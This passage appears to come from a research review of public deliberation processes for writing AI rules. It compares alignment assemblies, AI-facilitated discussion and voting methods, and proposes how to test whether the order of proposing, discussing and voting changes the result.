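The score is 1 if the judges split evenly, 0.36 if nine out of ten clearly agree, and 0 if they all do. Dong and colleagues averaged it over many cases. In groups that began with people on both sides, more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while disagreement hardly changed.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a constitution with specific rules, but the evidence is only correlational. The simulated judges are also an imperfect substitute for people. In the one comparison with human judges, on 20 university speech policies, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.48.

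*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as understood by Habermas, who did not want discussion to be steered towards agreement. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, though they were judging the idea without having seen any AI drafts.

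In the peacebuilding project described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, AI and human experts help to draft the collective statements. As a safeguard, all participants then vote on every statement, and the organisers count the votes without AI. Participants say how far they agree with each statement and also rank them, so the organisers don't mistake a statement that everyone accepts but few think important for a priority. A final vote like this lets participants reject a bad draft, but not restore a proposal that the drafters left out.

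### AI agents that speak for people

The Habermas Machine needs people to write, rank and criticise. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over the discussion. Participants helped divide a budget among four priorities on an AI topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and people's ownership of their data.

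Each participant went through three processes:

| Process | What the participant did | Who discussed the budget | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Discussion | Joined the discussion | The participant and four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic Agents | Gave an interview to an AI agent | That agent and other AI agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to the AI that wrote the policy | Nobody | 6.1 |

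The researchers recruited 746 Americans to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Participants rated both kinds of discussion as fairer than the single AI, and their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between speaking for themselves and having an agent speak for them. Anthis and colleagues report that, on a standard questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. When participants compared the three processes side by side, agents closed a little over half of the gap.

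Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after the agents' discussion. No group answered the survey twice without a discussion in between, so part of both changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The difference between them is small but statistically significant, which fits the idea that people reconsider more when they have to argue for themselves. But direct discussion involved only one human, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a meeting of several people.

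Anthis and colleagues randomized the order of the three processes for each participant. If everyone had tried the single AI last, its low rating might have come from boredom or from the contrast with a livelier discussion just before. Practice could matter too, since people may explain their priorities better the third time. Randomizing means each process comes first, second and third about equally often, so these effects should roughly cancel out in the averages.

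Participants tried the three processes in different orders, but this did not test the order of stages. In Pluralistic Agents, the interview always came before the discussion. The processes also differ in who speaks and how many agents take part, so a higher rating for one doesn't show when an organiser should propose, discuss or draft. A test of stage order would keep the people and agents the same and change, for instance, whether participants saw a draft budget before or after their interview.

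A separate experiment did randomise order within the discussion stage, though with AI agents representing simulated people. Five agents each sent one message per round, and another AI redrafted the budget after every round. Agents that spoke later had more influence, the opposite of what the first-speaker models predict. In a version with 6,000 discussions among Google's Gemini models, the final budget scored an average of 73.9 out of 100 for how well it matched the preferences of the person whose agent spoke first, and 75.7 for the person whose agent spoke fifth.

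The 1.8-point advantage of speaking last rather than first is small, but it is more than a quarter of the benefit of having an agent in the discussion at all, which was also small at 6.2 points. Final budgets scored 75.0 points for matching people's preferences in their own group and 68.8 in groups where they had no agent. Speaking last may have helped because the last speaker could answer everyone just before the next draft, while the agents had less reason to drift towards the first speaker because they were arguing for somebody else's fixed preferences.

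The same researchers had first asked simulated people to write rules in ordinary language for AI agents that work in large groups. In all 1,000 discussions, the drafting AI stopped at the earliest point allowed because the simulated people already agreed. They found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' texts, but also in 69% of other groups' texts, so many of them probably wanted similar things. They may also have accepted the first reasonable draft too readily. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because, when the total is fixed, anyone who wants more money for one priority has to take it from another.

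## Alignment assemblies that combined several stages

Public exercises on AI rules usually combine several stages, such as a vote, a discussion and a draft by staff. Six exercises held between 2023 and 2025 combined them in different orders. None randomly assigned people to different orders, so they can't show what another order would have produced. But we can often see at which stage a value entered, changed or disappeared. In the orders given here, a plus sign joins stages that ran at the same time.

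### Discussion after a survey

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to "make sure" of so that AI would be safe for the public. Participants used All Our Ideas, a website that shows people two ideas at a time and lets them add their own. The final list had 136 statements, of which the organisers wrote 92 and participants wrote 44, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023).

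The organisers wanted the results to guide tests of language models, so their seed statements covered kinds of harm, the people affected, and who should measure and reduce the harm. But participants' statements took the top five places. If a statement's origin made no difference to its rank, this would happen only about three times in a thousand. However, participants' statements joined the list later, so they probably appeared in fewer comparisons, and scores based on few comparisons are more likely to be very high or very low. Judging by the grammar, participants also seem to have written the two lowest-ranked statements, which were in favour of letting AI run wild or speak as freely as people do.

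Statements about oversight, public understanding and governance scored higher on average than statements about any specific kind of risk. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people care more about good governance than about particular risks. The format may have contributed to this result, because a statement asking for "sufficient regulations" could cover every risk on the list. Someone who mainly worries about disinformation would probably choose it over a statement about jobs.

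Moderators removed statements that the organisers could not act on, such as the claim that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The ranking therefore can't show how many people would have preferred no AI to well-governed AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports in a later review that more than 300 participants wanted to join follow-up conversations. The organisers contacted the first few volunteers, spoke to each for 15 to 30 minutes and chose six for a roundtable with OpenAI. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister during its 2024 assembly, says in remarks on the transcript website SayIt that the survey's 1,000 participants set the agenda for this discussion. The roundtable's main topic, overreliance on AI, came from the top-ranked statement, which is consistent with this. But the six also gave feedback on the organisers' recommendations, so the full order was V+P-W-D-W.

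The top-ranked statement combined a call for people to "understand fully" what AI systems are with the view that relying on something they don't understand was "a huge concern". The organisers' summary shifted the emphasis to avoiding overreliance. At the roundtable, one participant feared that AI would weaken people's ability to think independently, just as GPS had weakened their ability to find their way. Another learned only there that chatbots generally don't update themselves from users' conversations. The organisers then recommended both tests for overreliance and clearer public information, which covered both parts of the statement. However, participants never voted on the two parts separately, and the organisers report no second vote after the roundtable.

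Taiwan's 2024 assembly brought far more people into the discussion, but two accounts of its order conflict. In another transcript on SayIt, Tang describes about 400 people talking in rooms of ten, with software that showed them how far they agreed and how their ideas could fit together. The organisers used AI to help summarise all the rooms the same day, and more than 85% of participants then agreed with the final package of policies. Tang has also said that people first sent in ideas in reply to text messages, and that participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea went further. That account would make the order P-D-W-V.

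The official account describes a deliberative poll, in the order V-D-V. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* that the text messages went to 200,000 random numbers to recruit participants, and that 447 people joined 44 online groups. The organisers had written the policy options beforehand. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, adds that each group chose two questions for a panel of experts, and that 436 people completed the surveys before and after the event. The ministry reports ratings of separate proposals but no vote on a package. Several proposals had about 85% support, so Tang's figure may refer to those ratings. If so, participants did not vote on a package they had drafted themselves.

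Of the 15 proposals for which the ministry gives the change in support, 14 lost support. The exception was a proposal that large platforms use new technology to detect AI-generated content. Its support rose 2.6 points to 89%, and because the others fell, it moved from near the bottom of the 15 to third place. A proposal that platforms show users short lessons on recognising AI-generated content fell from fourth place to eleventh.

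The largest change by far was in support for a proposal to make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Support fell from 83.1% to 55.6%, and no other proposal lost as much as ten points. The disclosure proposal ranked last of the 15 both before and after the discussion, though beforehand it was last by less than a point. An organiser who looked only at the ranking would therefore have missed that it lost a third of its support.

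The ministry reports no control group, so some of these changes might have happened without the discussion. It says participants were more cautious after the event, which fits the small declines in support for most proposals but hardly explains the sharp drop in support for disclosure. Participants' average quiz score also rose slightly, from 3.5 correct answers to 4.0.

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, words the assembly's first question as a choice between more self-regulation by platforms and more government supervision. After the discussion, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71.5% agreed with both. Participants evidently wanted somebody to take responsibility, but they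 rated the two statements separately and didn't have to choose between them, which left the question unanswered.

One value, public participation, entered the official conclusions through the discussion. Several groups asked whether citizens should help make AI policy instead of leaving it to experts. *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then listed public participation first among three outcomes. The published ratings include only a narrower proposal, for citizens to oversee fact-checking, which had the third-lowest support of all 17 proposals. The ministry also connects the assembly with a draft law requiring online advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people, but labels for AI-generated content already had about 92% support before anyone discussed them.

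### Different ways of choosing a winner

The winner can depend on how a process turns participants' judgements into a result, as well as on the order of its stages. Two projects in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded ten teams in 2023, experimented with ways of doing this.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that popular votes favour the middle of current opinion over what some people have learned from experience. Their alternative is the moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation. They tested it with 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, one of which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

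The order was P-W-V. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the AI should consider in its answer. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could correct. After merging cards that expressed the same value, the researchers had 85 values. GPT-4 also wrote stories in which somebody moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second in a graph of the values, which ended up with 100 arrows.

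The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed for web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. In the standard version, the score of a value v is:

score(v) = (1 − d) / N + d × [sum of score(u) / out(u) over every value u with an arrow to v]

Here N is the number of values, out(u) is the number of arrows that leave u, and d is usually 0.85.

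Suppose there are four values for answering a frightened user. Participants judge "Ask what the user fears" to be wiser than both "Give the facts" and "Offer comfort". They also judge "Help the user decide" to be wiser than "Ask what the user fears". Asking has won two comparisons and helping to decide one, so a simple count ranks asking first. PageRank ranks helping to decide first, with a score of 0.12 compared with 0.10 for asking.

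Nobody in this example has compared helping to decide with giving facts or offering comfort. PageRank ranks helping to decide above both because it was judged wiser than another value that was judged wiser than them. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this kind of inference over one step, but say it needs more research.

In the real exercise, the researchers compared the two methods for one of the 85 values, "Informed Autonomy". It was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion, appearing in about 13 of their 60 interviews (22%). As the researchers added judgements from more participants, it rose to the top when ranked by PageRank on the "wiser value" judgements but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. A comparison of one value can't show how often the two methods would produce different winners.

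The stories may also have influenced the result. GPT-4 chose each character's starting value and was instructed to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Some participants who approved of a move from discipline to curiosity might also have approved of a well-written story about the opposite move. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

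Some values changed before anyone voted on them. One participant first said that the AI should tell the girl not to have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about the participant's own past decisions and then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that it should not encourage other religions. The chatbot explained the card twice more, and the participant accepted it "only with fellow Christians". The published transcript ends there and does not show the card gaining this limit. In the finished graph, the winning value in that area was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises individual conscience.

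Klingefjord and colleagues see this as progress from an ideological slogan to the value behind it. They may be right, but it also means that the participant's original rule never reached a vote. The 89% of participants who said their value had ended up in a fair position were judging the position of the card, not of what they had first proposed.

The other project, *Inclusive.AI* by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, randomised the voting method. It involved 183 people, including people with visual impairments and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They first talked to a chatbot about how an image generator should portray people when a prompt leaves this open, as in "A nurse is helping a CEO". They then discussed it in an online forum and voted on four options that the researchers had derived from such conversations (P-D-W-V). The options were to keep the current model,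 use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add tags to requests.

Some participants ranked the options. Others used quadratic voting, in which casting n votes for an option uses n² tokens. A participant with nine tokens can cast three votes for one option, or two votes for one option and one vote for each of five others. People can therefore express a strong preference, but doing so leaves them fewer votes for other options. The researchers also varied whether all participants had the same number of tokens or a fifth of the participants held four-fifths of the tokens.

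Among the 102 people in the first round, tracking preferences received the largest average share of a person's tokens in all four conditions, at 30% to 34%, although Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that different arrangements led to different winners. Only the runner-up differed, with using more information about the user second under ranking and adding tags second under quadratic voting.

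Both statements could be true. The averages give each person equal weight, but in two conditions a few people controlled most of the tokens. Under quadratic voting, an option's votes also aren't proportional to the tokens spent on it. The option with the highest average could therefore lose the vote.

The effect of the voting method was uncertain. It was statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.02), but not in one that allowed the effect to depend on how the tokens were distributed, and each condition had only about 25 people. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the random assignment did not test the effect of order.

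### Drafts by experts, staff and AI

A third project in the programme had people vote both before and after the main drafting. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They ran the process once for each subject. Each run involved 1,500 to 1,600 Americans, took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

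In each run, 250 to 300 people first read about the subject, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Software picked the answers with the broadest agreement, GPT-4 turned them into clauses, and the organisers decided which clauses to keep. Experts found through the organisers' own contacts then improved the draft. A second group of the same size commented on it, the organisers revised it again, and a final group of 1,000 voted. This makes the order P-V-W-P-W-V, close to the Habermas Machine's. Each group had different participants, so the results can't show whether anyone changed their view of the subject between the first draft and the last. Konya and colleagues did ask the first two groups, before and after their sessions, whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose each time.

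The first vote favoured answers that no demographic group disliked. An answer's score was the agreement rate in whichever group agreed with it least:

score = lowest agreement rate in any group

For example, on one screen of results about vaccines, the software estimated that 55% of participants agreed that the AI should give people all available information, and that 55% agreed that it should "steer clear of the topic". Across the seven age, religion and gender groups shown, the lowest agreement was 46% for giving information and 51% for avoiding the topic. Avoiding the topic would therefore rank higher, even though overall support was equal. If enough other answers scored above 51%, both would drop out, and the draft would not address a question on which the public was split.

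Final support was 75% for the guidelines on medical advice, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars and conflicts. It was at least 70% in every demographic group. Participants also rated the clauses separately. In the medical guidelines, 81% supported a clause telling the AI to make clear that it is not a doctor. Support was lowest, at 63%, for the clause with the most practical effect on users, which told the AI to offer scientific information but no diagnosis or treatment advice. The ratings cover the final text, so they don't show how people would have rated clauses that the experts or organisers removed.

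Konya and colleagues asked the final group about the guidelines as a whole before and after they rated the individual clauses. Support rose in every test of this kind. People may have understood the guidelines better after going through them, or felt they should approve a document after agreeing with most of its parts. An organiser who asks for overall approval at the end can therefore expect somewhat higher support than one who asks at the start.

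OpenAI's 2025 exercise on its Model Spec had no final public vote (V-P-W). Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the answers to each one to represent different opinions. The fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants could explain what was wrong with all four answers, but they could not add a fifth to the ranking.

OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers using the spec's rules. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Participants had not reviewed the spec, so this figure doesn't measure how many approved of it. Disagreement was most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so a new rule would make the most difference on these subjects.

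The drafting method affected which values became proposals. In one method, a reasoning model suggested changes to the spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, which a model checked against participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the AI to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

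OpenAI dropped other proposals during its internal review. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that participants could not see when they compared individual answers, such as the risk that a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. If participants had heard this argument before voting, some might have changed their minds.

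In 2026, some groups were planning exercises with more discussion. In September, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give citizens' deliberation a central place in international AI governance, was designing community assemblies. That month, Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent the world's population and be independent of AI companies and governments. An assembly on the pace of AI could consider stopping development, the kind of position that moderators removed from the 2023 survey. Both are still plans, so neither has results to trace from one stage to the next.

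### High agreement after filtering

The six completed exercises differ in who wrote the options and in whether the organisers can tell if anyone changed their mind:

| Exercise | Order | Who wrote the options | Same opinions measured before and after? | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on AI risks and roundtable | V+P-W-D-W | Organisers and participants | No | Participants' statements took the top five places, and the emphasis moved to overreliance | Few comparisons for late statements; the organisers' reading of a two-part statement |
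| Taiwan's assembly | V-D-V in the official account; P-D-W-V in Tang's | Organisers, in the official account | Yes, with no reported control group | Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points | Briefing, experts' answers or a repeated survey |
| Collective dialogues | P-V-W-P-W-V | Participants, GPT-4, organisers and experts | Yes, on support for the final guidelines and on whether the public has useful insights | Both rose | Better understanding, a wish to be consistent, or a repeated question |
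| Moral graph | P-W-V | Participants and GPT-4 | No | "Informed Autonomy" rose by PageRank but slipped by direct votes | Persuasive stories; a comparison of only one value |
| Inclusive.AI | P-D-W-V | Researchers, based on conversations | Not for the four options | The runner-up differed between voting methods | Chance, with about 25 people per condition |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise | V-P-W | OpenAI | No | Some proposals entered the spec and others dropped out in review | Choice of prompts; the models' reading of the spec |

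Several of these exercises ended with high agreement. The Collective Intelligence Project found only a few divisive statements for every few hundred that people agreed on, and concludes that the public is less divided over AI than policymakers seem to be. But an organiser can produce high agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose participants propose 100 rules, of which 70 have 80% support and 30 have 50%, so the average support is 71%. If the organiser keeps only the 20 most popular rules, the average rises to 80%, and the 30 divisive rules disappear from the results.

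The collective dialogues filtered proposals in this way, so the 75% to 81% support for the final guidelines reveals little about how much people disagreed at the start. It does show real agreement on the final text, because the 1,000 people in the last vote had not taken part in the filtering. At least 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents supported each set of guidelines, even on vaccines. A developer could reasonably adopt those clauses. But the vote does not show that Americans agree about what an AI should say on vaccines, because the process favoured the points on which they agreed. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process has no direct way to handle issues that must be decided without consensus.

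According to the official account of Taiwan's assembly, nobody removed proposals between the two surveys, yet most proposals had over 80% support in both. High agreement can therefore occur without filtering by votes. The organisers may have left out disputed options when they wrote the list, or people may approve of most reasonable proposals when they can rate each one separately. Many of those who wanted platforms to take primary responsibility also wanted the government to do so, which supports the second explanation.

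Agreement looks much lower when options compete. In Inclusive.AI, participants had to divide their tokens among four options, and the leading one received only about a third of them on average. The participants were not necessarily more divided than the people in Taiwan, since many may have found two or three options acceptable. But the organisers learned from the token split what people would give up to get the option they preferred.

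An organiser who filters proposals can find out how much disagreement the filter hid by including some of the rejected ones on the final ballot. If the 2023 survey had included the statement against developing AI at all, the organisers could have compared that statement's score with those of the calls for regulation.

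## Testing whether the order changed the result

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned the order of proposing, discussing and voting in a process for writing AI rules. In the closest study, Anthis and colleagues randomised the order in which people tried three complete processes but kept the order of stages within each process fixed. They also write that their simple budget task makes it hard to detect changes in what groups decide. An organiser who wants to know whether the order changed the rules would have to run a new experiment.

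### Comparing two orders

A simple experiment would compare P-D-V with V-P-D-V. Half the groups write rules, discuss them and vote. The other half vote on a starting list first, then follow the same three steps. Each group works separately and produces its own final list, so each counts as one trial of its order. The topic, background information, total time and voting rule are the same for every group.

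The organiser should assign each whole group to an order at random, ideally by having software choose the order once the group is complete. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a weaker arrangement. Groups of three did several tasks with an AI facilitator, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks but recruited separately for each order. If the recruits for one order signed up on a Monday morning and those for another on a Saturday, the results could differ because different kinds of people took part.

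If the starting list appeared only in V-P-D-V, those groups would have more rules to choose from. To avoid this, the organiser could add it to the P-D-V groups' lists after they write their own proposals and before they discuss them. Every final ballot would then contain some of the same statements, so the votes could be compared. Each voter should see the ballot in a separate random order, since Fioravanti and Terzopoulou show that the order of presentation alone can reverse a result.

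The extra vote also takes time, which P-D-V groups could spend watching an unrelated video, as Li and colleagues' control group did. If the two orders still led to different rules, the cause could be either voting on the starting list or reading it. A third set of groups that read the list without voting would separate these two effects.

Li and colleagues used participants' earlier answers to put at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy in each group. Copying this method could spoil a test of stage order, because asking people beforehand for their positions on AI rules is a kind of vote and would turn P-D-V into something close to V-P-D-V. The organiser could balance the groups by age or political affiliation instead.

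### Telling an effect from chance

Two groups that follow the same order will also write different lists, just as the parallel "worlds" in the music experiment ended up with different hits. An organiser who runs each order only once can't tell whether the order or chance caused the difference between the lists.

With several runs, the organiser can check whether lists from the same order resemble one another more than lists from different orders do. The organiser can then regroup the runs in every possible way and count how often a gap at least as large appears. Six runs, three of each order, can form two sets of three in ten ways, so even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in ten. Eight runs, four of each order, can form two sets of four in 35 ways, so the chance falls to about 3%. Four runs per order is therefore the minimum for the usual 5% threshold, and it would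 be enough only if the order had a large effect.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is how far two final lists overlap:

overlap = ideas on both lists / ideas on either list

If two lists have 95 ideas each and share 70, they contain 95 + 95 − 70 = 120 different ideas, so they overlap by 70/120, or 58%. People who don't know which order produced each list should judge whether two differently worded rules express the same idea.

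The overlap depends on the formula. If the organiser divides 70 by 95 instead, the same two lists have an overlap of 74%. If half of the 95 ideas on each list also appeared on the other, as was roughly true of the public's constitution and Anthropic's, the formula above would give an overlap of only 33%.

A change in the top-ranked rule is easier to explain to the public but more sensitive to chance. Suppose the rule "The AI should give its own opinion when asked" ranks first in six of ten P-D-V runs and three of ten V-P-D-V runs. If the order made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. Two rules with almost equal support can also swap places if one person changes their mind.

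Kendall's τ, which measured how people changed places in the 2023 chatbot poll, can also compare rankings of the statements that appear on every ballot. If one group ranks five rules A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two are reversed, so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. As with overlap, the organiser has to compare τ between runs that propose, discuss and vote in different orders with τ between runs that use the same order.

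To measure how many minority proposals survive, the organiser needs a definition of "minority" that doesn't depend on the groups' own votes. People from the same population who weren't in any group could rate all the proposals, and the organiser could count any proposal with less than 40% support as a minority proposal. Suppose P-D-V groups write 40 minority proposals and keep 12, while V-P-D-V groups write 20 and keep 8. The survival rate is higher in V-P-D-V (40% against 30%), but more minority proposals reach the final lists in P-D-V (12 against 8). The organiser should report both the rate and the number, because an order can prevent a proposal from being written as well as eliminate it later.

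If groups give their rules weights, the similarity measure that Anthis and colleagues used for budgets also works. It is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. For example, weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 differ from weights of 30, 30, 30 and 10 by a total of 20, so their similarity is 90.

None of these measures shows which list people would rather live with, but *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a way to find out. The researchers showed 51 people two AI constitutions in random order and asked which they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI behaviour for the US population. Another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the full documents. To test stage order, researchers could have each rater compare two randomly chosen lists, one produced under each order, so that one unusually good list wouldn't decide the result.

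### How many people the test needs

Suppose 50% of people would support a rule under one order and 60% under the other. The number of people needed in each order is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support. The 1.96 limits the risk of detecting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 people per order.

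This assumes that everyone votes independently, but people who have talked to one another tend to vote alike. To allow for this, the organiser multiplies the number by:

1 + (group size − 1) × within-group correlation

The correlation is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all vote the same way. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each order needs about 730 people, or 73 groups. If the correlation were 1, the multiplier would be 10, and a group of ten would provide no more information than one person.

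| Support under the two orders | People per order if all vote independently | People per order in groups of ten | Groups per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 171 | 18 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 | 730 | 73 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,964 | 297 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot would give a better estimate. But even in the first row, each order needs more groups than the Geneva experiment had in total. Experiments with four groups per condition can detect only very large differences in how people vote.

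The organiser also has to recruit extra people, because some will leave. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) reports an online group exercise that 824 people joined. The researchers excluded every group of four in which somebody failed to finish, which left 187 groups, or 748 people. If people dropped out independently at the same rate, about a fifth of groups of ten would lose at least one member. Excluding those groups would mean recruiting many more people, and it could bias the result if one order bored people into leaving more often than the other. It would be better to keep incomplete groups and count them under the order they received.

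Participants in that exercise earned an average of £9.99 for about 35 minutes. At the same rate, a two-hour session with 1,460 people would cost about £50,000 in payments alone. This is a lot for a research team but affordable for a large AI developer.

An organiser who tests 20 rules separately should expect about one false positive if the order has no effect. Choosing the main measure before the experiment reduces this risk. Anthis and colleagues registered three hypotheses beforehand and adjusted their satisfaction results for running nine related tests.

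### Cheaper checks

An organiser with a single event can test how discussion affects a vote by having groups discuss the issues in different orders, as the New Haven researchers did. Half the groups would discuss rules on privacy first, the other half would start with rules on medical advice, and everyone would vote on both subjects between the two sessions. This would not test the effect of proposing rules earlier or later.

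An organiser can use hidden duplicates to test whether it matters when a proposal is added to the list. The organiser writes the same rule in two ways, such as "The AI should explain how it reached an answer" and "The AI should say how it arrived at its answer". They add one version, chosen at random, at the start and the other near the end, and show each participant only one.

Suppose the early version gets 74% support from 300 voters and the late version gets 66% from 50. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −6 to 22, so one pair is weak evidence. With ten such pairs and the same average difference, the interval would narrow to roughly 4 to 12 if the pairs were independent. Comparing only the votes that both versions received in the same period would show how much of the gap came from different people voting late. Moderators need to know about the duplicates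 so that they don't merge them, and the organiser should tell participants about them afterwards.

Tracing takes even less work if the organiser plans for it. Each proposal gets a number when it arrives, and staff record every vote, edit, merger and removal under that number. In the 2023 collective constitution, published records of this kind showed that moderators had dropped a rule about reporting illegal activity before anyone could vote on it.

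Tracing is harder when ideas come up in conversation. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) note in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* that little empirical work has systematically followed how assemblies develop or discard ideas. *Dialogue to Decision*, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used language models to trace suggestions from the transcripts of a student assembly to its final recommendations. Large gaps between the two often came from productive filtering, but the analysis also found workable ideas that the assembly had overlooked.

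The thesis behind the project, *From Dialogue to Decision* (2025), combined the transcripts with a survey to find out why delegates changed their votes. The main reasons were edits to the recommendations, changes of opinion, and strategic shifts after the assembly's priorities changed. Of these, only a change of opinion means that discussion altered what a delegate wanted. If support for a rule rises from 40% to 60% after an edit, the new wording may have attracted people whose views had not changed. Including both the old and new wording on the final ballot would help show whether this had happened.

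An organiser who records preferences at several points can also check which of them predict the final vote. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process in which people rated projects online, discussed them in groups, saw how much support other groups had given them, and then divided points individually. Early ratings, the choices of a person's own group and support from other groups all predicted whether that person gave a project points. The odds ratio for broad support from other groups was 2.94, which would raise a 50% chance of receiving points to about 75%. But good projects probably attract support at every stage, so these results don't prove that seeing other groups' choices changed anyone's vote.

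Tracing is most informative when combined with random assignment, because the organiser can then see at which stage the two orders began to produce different lists. On its own, tracing can't show whether a proposal would have survived under a different order.

### Accepting an unwelcome result

Two orders could produce the same rules but leave the losing voters with different feelings about the result. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied what helps people accept decisions they dislike. Their 181 participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour.

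The researchers randomly varied two parts of the process. About half the participants had given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI a week earlier, describing their lives and their views on work. After voting on each proposal, about half the participants explored a map of other participants and could listen to recordings of the experiences behind their views. They had to open the profiles of three people, one likely to oppose the proposal, one likely to be in the middle and one likely to support it. The researchers then arranged for everyone to see a decision that went against their own vote.

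The table shows the effect of the map on participants who hadn't given an interview, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of the map |
|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group reached the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 (p = 0.06) |
| Support for the policy | +0.10 (not significant) |

The map made people trust decisions more without noticeably changing what they wanted. An organiser who compared only the winning rules would have missed the increase in trust.

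Among people who had given an interview, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If they are right, asking participants to put a lot of work into proposals could make a defeat harder to accept. But the interview also made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations.

Everyone voted before hearing other people's experiences and learned the result afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether hearing those experiences before the vote would work better. To find out, an organiser could vary the order and then ask people on the losing side whether they trust the result and would accept it. The comparison should cover people who opposed the same rule, since the order may change who loses.

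Acceptance is also a poor guide to whether the rules reflect what the public wants. Fulay and colleagues fixed every decision and chose the profiles on the map so that average support matched the announced result, yet the map still increased trust. A developer could use a similar display to make people more comfortable with rules it had chosen itself.

### Simulated participants

Language models can play the participants for far less money. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o repeat foreign-policy experiments that originally involved 771 human groups. They estimate that simulating all these groups on three tasks cost about $980.

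In five of the six comparisons, the simulated groups and the human groups responded to a change in the scenario in the same direction. For example, both took more risks when the scenario described an epidemic in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved.

However, in the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, agents seldom changed their initial preferences. In one group, four agents favoured a policy certain to save 200 people, and a fifth favoured a gamble that would save either all 600 or nobody. After seven rounds of argument, all five still held their initial preferences. This may be partly because the instructions told agents to stay in character and remain consistent with their earlier messages.

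This is a serious problem for testing stage order, because one of the main reasons to discuss before voting is that people may change their minds. If agents rarely change theirs, simulated votes before and after a discussion will look much the same, even if people's votes would change. An organiser could then wrongly conclude that the order makes no difference.

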